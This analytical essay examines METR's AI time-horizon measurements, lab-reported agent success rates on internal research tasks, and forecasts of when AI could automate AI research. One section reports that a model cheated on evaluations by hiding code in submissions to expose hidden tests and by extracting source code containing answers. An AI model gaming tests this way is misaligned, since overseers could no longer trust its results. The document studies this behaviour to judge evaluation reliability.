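Of the three task sources, only RE-Bench consists entirely of machine learning research engineering, and it supplied seven (4%) of the 170 original tasks. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks, of which 157 come from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and five (2%) from RE-Bench. HCAST also covers machine learning, alongside cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of HCAST, mentions a task in which the agent must find small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. The suite therefore has at least five machine learning research engineering tasks, but most of it is ordinary software work.

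RE-Bench affects the time horizons of the strongest models more than its share of the suite suggests, because tasks of eight hours or more largely determine where a strong model's curve falls to 50%. RE-Bench supplied seven of the 14 tasks of that length in the original suite and supplies five of the 31 in the current one.

METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks, which include all of RE-Bench. Most models' horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the missing RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 had always passed the RE-Bench task of training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. On three other RE-Bench tasks, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

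METR takes this mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can move the result. It also says that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation problems, and Anthropic's own tests also suggest this. If so, the model's horizon on this sort of research engineering is longer than its headline horizon, but RE-Bench can't measure how much longer because Opus 4.6 passes nearly all of it. By contrast, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. A headline horizon is an average over a mixture of tasks that differs from the mixture in a laboratory's work.

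### The series to mid-2026

The table lists 50% horizons for some leading models. All but the last two come from METR's January 2026 table for the current suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
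| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | very wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The January figures contain a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, and the correction lowered those of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview include the correction, but those for Opus 4.5, in both the table and the worked example, do not. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was therefore probably somewhat larger than the table suggests.

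Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Later estimates vary with the starting year and the task suite. The last column of the table below shows the doubling times for the current suite as growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year |
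|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

(The current suite's figure since 2019 borrows the old suite's results for models from before 2023.)

These doubling times also predate the March correction, but later data have changed them little. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, used METR's results file up to April 2026 and found a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

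Errors in individual horizons tend to affect all models alike, since unusually easy tasks raise every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single point on it. But changing the tasks shifted the trend as well. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which accounts for much of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original data also had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a laboratory could have raised its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

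Whether the faster pace will last is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, attributes it to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

Equal steps on METR's chart may also represent unequal gains. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the time the task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they scored each model's ability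 without converting it into hours, the scores closely followed METR's published curve. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of improvement on these tasks, even if the time horizons are less exact than they look.

### Above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. A model that strong passes nearly all the tasks, so the position of its curve depends on a few long ones, and the lengths of most of those are estimates.

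METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly the measure can fail in this range. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three horizons from the same attempts:

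- With cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With those attempts left out, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Even if the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would take more than a year to grow that much.

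None of the three rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The model's time horizon therefore contributed almost nothing to the judgement about automated research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions. In early September, the last model on METR's tracker was still Mythos Preview.

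### Failure risk within a task

Since success falls as tasks get longer, it is natural to picture an agent running a steady risk of a fatal mistake as it works. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed this reading. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length h, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

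P = 2^(−t/h)

This simple rule fitted the original data well, but it implies that success rates fall more steeply with task length than METR's curves show. Under the rule, a model's 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it is only 9%. For 40-hour tasks, the rule gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of about 0.3%, compared with 22% from the logistic curve.

Other analysts fitted more flexible curves, which suggested that the hazard rate declines, meaning that the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

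Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curve can't support this conclusion either, because each point on it averages over different tasks. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and that the risk within each task never changes. Average success is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. If these figures are read as success over time on a single task, they imply a failure rate of about 0.32 per hour in the first hour, 0.16 over the next three and 0.05 over the last 12. The risk seems to fall to less than a sixth of its starting level only because, as tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the half with the 16-hour half-life.

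Zhao proves that a model's logistic curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk of failure within tasks if its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's horizons easily meet this condition.

Repeated attempts at the same task offer some further evidence because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using these attempts and found no model whose results clearly indicated a falling risk. In the original data, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising risk. On the current suite, five leading models allowed the strictest comparison, which used attempts made at different times, and the results pointed to a rising risk for only three of them. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

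This is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The result also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of an eight-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data. If long tasks are harder from the start, a rising "risk" isn't evidence that agents deteriorate as they work.

The difference matters for research projects, which can last for weeks. Breaking a project into shorter pieces and checking each one could help a good deal if agents' mistakes compound, but it would help much less if long projects are hard because they contain harder problems. The 22% success rate that the curve predicts for Opus 4.5 at 40 hours is compatible with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would need to have agents repeatedly attempt the same task at several lengths.

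## Longer tasks and tests of research judgement

By early 2026 METR's task suite had too few tasks that the strongest models failed. Its tasks were also well-specified, and Lee points out that much real work is not. In a workplace, people often have to find out what needs doing, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's next round of measurements, published on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The study covers public models, so models still inside the laboratories could be more advanced.

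### A horizon of about a working week

For Claude Opus 4.6, the old suite gave a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein insisting that people take warnings about the noise in such estimates literally. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones.

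*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 3.3 times that of Opus 4.6, which came out seven months earlier. That is about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, close to the reported trend. But the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and 40 hours is within the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6.

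A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth per year. It is longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models released since 2024, but shorter than the 131 days for models released since 2023. Both January figures came from the earlier task suite, and changing the tasks had already shifted the trend once. The new figure is therefore good evidence that rapid growth has continued, but weak evidence that the pace has changed.

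As tasks get longer, measuring how long they take humans becomes harder than testing AI systems on them. About half of the human attempts in METR's original data failed. At that rate, collecting three successful attempts at a 40-hour task could take six attempts and 240 hours of expert work. Estimating a task's length takes much less work, but METR's earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time. With errors of that size, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160.

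Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks if some estimates are too high and others too low, but a shared bias would not. If every long task took a quarter of its estimated time, the models would reach a true 40-hour horizon two doublings later than the chart implied, which would take about seven months at the reported pace. A bias that affected only the longest tasks would also distort the doubling time, because the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks.

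### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

METR also tested two kinds of work in which no program can check the answer. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own job and requires a good deal of research judgement. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find a task that depends on it, and foresee how a model might get a high score without having the ability. A design can look sensible and still fail in any of these ways. Experienced human designers missed the flaw in RE-Bench that let the agent copy a reference model instead of training one.

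News reports differ on how well the models did. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. But "borderline above the bar" is hard to reconcile with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. On either account, the best models were at most near the bar, and METR had not obtained an evaluation it wanted to use.

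Usefulness to METR is a demanding standard because its researchers already know the obvious ideas and the common mistakes, so a competent but familiar design may add nothing for them. A fair comparison would also need designs by people, with all the designs scored by researchers who did not know whether a person or a model wrote each one. If most of the human designs were also useless, a score of zero for the models would be much weaker evidence of poor research judgement.

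In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is relevant to AI research because researchers also have to judge whether reasoning holds up before an experiment can settle the matter. The comparison is imperfect because machine learning ideas usually do get tested eventually, even if the test is slow and expensive, while philosophical arguments may never be. A model could therefore be poor at grading such arguments and still learn from the results of earlier experiments how to pick good new ones.

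The two tests cover different parts of research judgement, and an agent might be much better at one than the other. The agents in the Princeton-led experiment, for example, were better at proposing directions than at interpreting their evidence. An agent with that weakness can waste a good idea even if all its code is correct.

### A separate skill or a delay

One interpretation is that research judgement is a separate skill that time horizons on checkable tasks do not measure. How companies train their models gives some reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Naam adds that benchmark designers also favour clear-cut tasks, because a machine can score them.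 Training and testing may therefore both concentrate on the abilities that are easiest to check.

METR's philosophy test supports this view because the task is short. Grading an argument presumably takes a person minutes or hours, so if length were the main obstacle, models with week-long horizons should find it easy. The rejected papers are weaker evidence. A research paper often takes months of human work, so agents with horizons of a week or less might have failed even if their judgement had been as good as their engineering. Their errors look like failures of judgement, but the experiment did not separate the effects of judgement and length.

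The other interpretation is that judgement improves along with engineering, after a delay. METR's ratings of evaluation designs fit this view, having risen within a year from clearly below the bar to about level with it. Some people inside the laboratories also expect the gap to close. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who has "no confidence" that people will keep their advantage in ideas for long, though colleagues say agents still lack research taste.

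Which interpretation is right affects how far judgement lags behind performance on checkable tasks. Suppose that models' horizon on judgement-heavy tasks is a tenth of their horizon on checkable ones, and that both double every 3.6 months. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so judgement would be only 12 months behind. With a hundredfold gap, it would be 24 months behind. The delay stays the same if both horizons grow at the same rate. If judgement grows more slowly, the delay gets longer every year, and a rising headline horizon becomes a worse guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

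METR's ratings cannot provide the growth rate for this calculation. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are positions relative to one threshold, the distance between them is unknown, and a model might cross the threshold soon after reaching it or stay near it for years. To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers would need judgement tasks of several difficulties, with human results on each, and would have to repeat the tests as new models came out. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations but said that the field needs many more of them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the study, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

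## Success rates on the laboratories' own research tasks

AI companies, unlike outside testers, can measure how well agents do on the tasks that researchers give them in the course of their work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published such a measure in 2026. Real tasks come with vague instructions, unreliable tools and code that few outsiders have seen, so they are a fairly direct test of whether skill on benchmarks carries over to work in a laboratory. But the human completion times are estimates, and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents.

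### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" for its first figures, in September. This is an AI agent that judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Each task goes into a band, such as two to four hours, based on the estimated time a person would need. The success rate for a band is the share of its tasks that succeeded, excluding those with uncertain outcomes.

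Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can make a large difference to the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the calculated rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Open-ended tasks are probably overrepresented among the unclear ones, since it is easier to check that a script works than that someone has interpreted an experiment correctly.

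OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The tasks therefore sample the whole organisation's work, most of which is not choosing research directions.

The September post found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but it counted tasks completed with a person's help as successes. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. For example, if agents complete 60 of 100 tasks and a person steps in on 35 of those 60, the success rate is 60% if the assisted tasks count and 25% if they don't.

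OpenAI reported in its November post that the rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so combining the September and November figures into one trend would be a mistake.

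TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such mistakes, the success rates are too high.

### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

OpenAI also calculated success rates by type of work for 1 August to 18 October. The table combines the rates in its post with others that TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), took from the post. Communication and analysis are broader categories than most of the others.

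| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did worse on inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, than on anything else in the table. This is ordinary engineering, and a program can usually test the results, so the lack of a clear pass mark can't be the only thing that makes laboratory work hard for agents. The low rate might be because serving systems are large and specific to the company, and a change that works by itself may break something elsewhere. Part of the spread between types of work may also come from differences in length,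 since answering a technical question probably takes a person less time than building a training environment.

Some evidence that doesn't depend on an AI classifier supports the high rate on technical questions, though it can't confirm the 72% figure. OpenAI's September post reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that those questions moved to.

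Large differences between types of work make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring makes up 30% of the tasks researchers delegate and serving makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 41%. If monitoring's share grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents have not improved at either type of task.

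The mix of tasks may have shifted in this way. Between January and August, agents' work grew in every category, but especially in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table. Dividing tasks into bands by length only partly solves this problem, because the mix can change within a band too. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and that the rise from 23% to 46% therefore doesn't isolate an improvement in the models.

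Success rates also don't show where the ideas came from. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November post. According to Infobae, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them had come up with the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. A suggestion like Codex's could matter more than dozens of completed tasks, but a count of completed tasks might not include it.

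### The measures from Google and Anthropic

Between OpenAI's two posts, Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its release of Gemini 4 Argon. The chart gives agents' success rates on internal tasks of different lengths, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. It is mainly useful for checking OpenAI's results against those of a second company.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude finds out why a data pipeline has broken, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

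The index weights each task by the human working time it represents. If Claude leads ten one-hour tasks and a person leads one 30-hour task, the index is 10 of 40 hours, or 25%, even though Claude led ten of the 11 tasks. The weighting keeps many small tasks from dominating the result.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared, because OpenAI's figure is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated, while Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development work. If a laboratory's researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents succeed at 46% of those, agents complete only 23% of all such tasks. Anthropic's index can also rise without Claude becoming more capable, if staff become more willing to hand over whole tasks.

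The definition of leading can also exaggerate a change. In an extreme case, if Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, the index would go from zero to 100%. This effect may explain part of the actual increase in the index, since a model that improves steadily will pass the threshold on many similar tasks at about the same time. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the index. Generous ratings would raise its level, but they would make a steady share look like a rising one only if they became more generous over those six months.

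### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He argues from these figures that the benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real research.

The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. These problems can have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% (0.8/0.9) of the possible ones to reach 80% overall.

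The benchmark figures in the comparison come from METR's 80% horizons, which reach about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam extends them to newer models with a rule of thumb based on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles roughly every five points on the index, so a model ten points higher should have a horizon four times as long. The resulting estimates are 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

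Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario implied. Whether the gap is widening matters more to forecasts than its size, because a constant gap only delays each milestone. Naam grants that steady exponential growth would make up even a hundredfold difference in about seven doublings.

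In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania, another sceptic, replied to a critic who had cited the exponential growth of METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench as reasons to expect very powerful AI soon. He used Naam's chart as evidence that such graphs can mislead.

### Expert hours and delegated tasks

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their task times on different people. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a task they finish in 16 minutes could take METR's participants up to 160 minutes. At 160 minutes, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would leave a gap of 1.8- to 6.6-fold.

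OpenAI's estimates may not refer to experienced staff. The September post describes them only as the time "a human" would take, and a classifier's estimates might well be for a competent outsider, in which case they need no correction. Even if the correction is right, it doesn't make the benchmark hours a good guide to automation, because a laboratory that wants to replace its own engineers has to compare agents with those engineers, who take less time. A model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks might then replace less than an hour of an insider's work.

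METR gives every model the same tasks, but a laboratory's researchers choose which tasks to delegate based on what they think current agents can do, which also complicates the comparison. If they delegate only the tasks that suit agents, the success rates overstate how well agents do research work in general, and Naam's case becomes stronger.

But researchers may also become more ambitious as models improve. If they delegate any task that they think the agent has at least an even chance of completing, a better model would bring in new borderline tasks, and the average success rate might hardly move even though agents were doing far more. OpenAI says that researchers have been delegating more higher-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length accounts for the longer ones, but a three-hour task in October could still be harder than one in March. To the extent that tasks of the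 same length became harder, OpenAI's figures understate the improvement.

The two effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the published rates which is larger. A company could find out by keeping a sample of past requests and giving the same ones to each new model. Where requests can be fully reconstructed, the tasks would stay fixed, as METR's do, and be as messy as real work.

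### Two trends from the same four numbers

OpenAI's success rates for the two bands are just enough to draw a logistic curve of the kind METR uses. This calculation places each band at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one, so the two points are one doubling apart.

In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, which correspond to odds of 0.30 and 0.15, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success. At that rate, the odds reach 1 (a 50% success rate) when the length is halved 1.74 times from 2.8 hours, to about 51 minutes. They reach 4 (an 80% success rate) after two more halvings, at about 13 minutes.

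In October the rates were 46% and 35%, or odds of 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the task length multiplied the odds by 0.63, so the curve had become flatter. Its 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. Raising the odds from 1 to 4, which is an 80% success rate, takes three halvings of task length instead of two, so the 80% horizon is only about 16 minutes.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Over the same period, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. Both trends come from the same four percentages, so someone who expects research to be automated soon can cite the first while a sceptic cites the second.

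The second trend is much less secure because it comes from a two-point fit whose 80% values lie far outside the data, at less than a tenth of the shorter band's midpoint. Small errors in the success rates can therefore change the 80% horizon greatly. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, it would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be under seven minutes. The fit gives a shorter 80% horizon when agents do better on long tasks, as can also happen with METR's curves. Over the same range, the 50% horizon varies only from about 2.0 to 2.3 hours.

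The trends no longer disagree if the fit is changed slightly to use one slope for both months, as METR's best-predicting fit did for all models. The two resulting curves are within 1.5 percentage points of each of OpenAI's four percentages.

| Fit | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate slopes, 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
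| One slope, 50% horizon | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| One slope, 80% horizon | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

With a single slope, the horizons at every success rate have the same doubling time, which is close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest benchmark results. The four percentages therefore can't establish that laboratory work is falling behind the benchmarks, though they don't prove that it is keeping up. The assumed midpoints matter less, because placing the tasks at the bottom of each band, at two and four hours, would shorten every horizon by about 29% and leave the doubling time unchanged.

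Naam had more data than these four numbers, because he used OpenAI's month-by-month series. His figure of 16 minutes matches the October value from separate slopes, but it includes an upward adjustment that the calculation here lacks, so the agreement may be a coincidence. He found slow growth only over June to October. That period includes the weeks after 7 August when OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in higher-security research environments, which may have limited what researchers could do with their strongest model. The most useful evidence would be success rates over a longer period on tasks of ten minutes to an hour, since an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes falls within that range.

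The gap in level is also smaller at 50% success. If GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon is 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's October data, compared with Naam's 33-fold gap at 80%. Outside contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers, so differences in human expertise could account for most of the gap at 50%, but only if OpenAI's estimates are for insiders.

A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. Agents would reach the benchmark figure on real tasks in about a year and a half at 3.5 months per doubling, but would need almost eight years at 19 months per doubling. Zvi, who expects the faster outcome, thinks what OpenAI and Anthropic have reported about their own research is consistent with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

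### Failures that researchers can catch

The right success rate to track depends on how easily people can catch failures. In May, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% horizons doesn't measure reliable performance, and that nobody knows whether the trend would hold at 95% or 99%. For work that nobody checks, he is right that a 50% chance of success is of little use.

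A researcher who checks the result can save time by delegating even if the agent often fails, as long as writing the instructions and checking the result are quick. For example, an agent might have a 46% chance of succeeding at a three-hour task, with the researcher doing the whole task by hand after a failure. If instructions and checking take 20 minutes, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours, so delegating saves about a third of the time. If they take an hour and a half, the average is slightly over three hours and delegating saves nothing.

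OpenAI's researchers evidently think delegation is often worth it. By October the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. At daily peaks, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer to a separate question about giving up the team's computing power was 30%.

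The survey was hypothetical, and running time can include much wasted work. Some interviewees complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that someone has to review closely before using it at scale. But researchers probably wouldn't use agents this much if they helped only on tasks of 16 minutes or less. Researchers seem to get value from agents on tasks much longer than those they could leave an agent to do unsupervised.

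## How long a horizon would be long enough

The argument from long horizons to takeover assumes that at some horizon AI can do most or all of a laboratory's work. Proposals for that horizon run from a few days to ten years of human working time, and one forecaster's uncertainty range extends to 1,200 years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the AI must be able to do. An agent that works under a researcher's direction needs a shorter horizon than one that replaces all of a company's engineers. The type of task matters too, because agents usually do worse on a laboratory's real work than on benchmark tasks that take a human equally long.

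### Hours and days

In November 2025, METR published a report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with researchers without AI. It regards such a speed-up as a precursor to significant takeover risk.

The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. For a pessimistic forecast, METR resampled its data many times and extrapolated the trend in each sample. It assumed OpenAI had models 60 days ahead of its releases, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most similar methods would give a horizon under 20 hours. METR judged even this to be "below what we consider necessary" for catastrophic risk.

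If reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes 10% as long as writing it by hand would have, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if the agent works instantly. METR thinks detailed review takes longer than this in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that need very little oversight. An agent with a 20-hour horizon fails half of 20-hour tasks, and METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long. It also expected agents to do worse outside benchmarks. In an early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers, METR had found little or no benefit from AI tools, although the models of the time already had horizons of about an hour.

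METR named a horizon that was too short, but not one that would be long enough. Models have since passed the horizon it named. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and later models reportedly reach about 40. METR's forecast was for OpenAI's models on an older task suite, so these figures don't strictly refute it, but nobody can now dismiss the risk on the grounds that horizons are under 20 hours.

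Some researchers had already named 40 hours as a milestone. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Four of the researchers described a progression from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. One asked when models would reach "the 40-hour task horizon" and guessed it might take five more doublings. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is right, models reached 40 hours about a year after the interviews, and people at OpenAI still direct the research.

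OpenAI's standard for an "automated research intern" is similar in length, since it includes some tasks of a few days, but OpenAI doesn't specify a success rate. A horizon of a few days may well be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks, but it is little help in predicting when the company could do without that person.

### Months and years

Forecasters who ask when AI could replace research engineers require much more. In *Timelines Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI agent that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition includes running experiments but not choosing them.

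Eli Lifland thought this would take an 80% horizon of six months on real work, timed against the best engineers. His 80% interval ran from one week to 12 years. For tasks like METR's, with people timed as METR does, he raised the requirement to ten years, with an interval of one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, with an interval of 16 to 4,000 hours. All these figures are in working time, at 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year, so Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours, about 80 times Jurkovic's 240.

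Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes if METR scored them as it scores AI, because they failed so many of the longer tasks. An AI system with a fairly modest horizon could therefore outperform people at many coding tasks. He expected a system with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research with a little human help.

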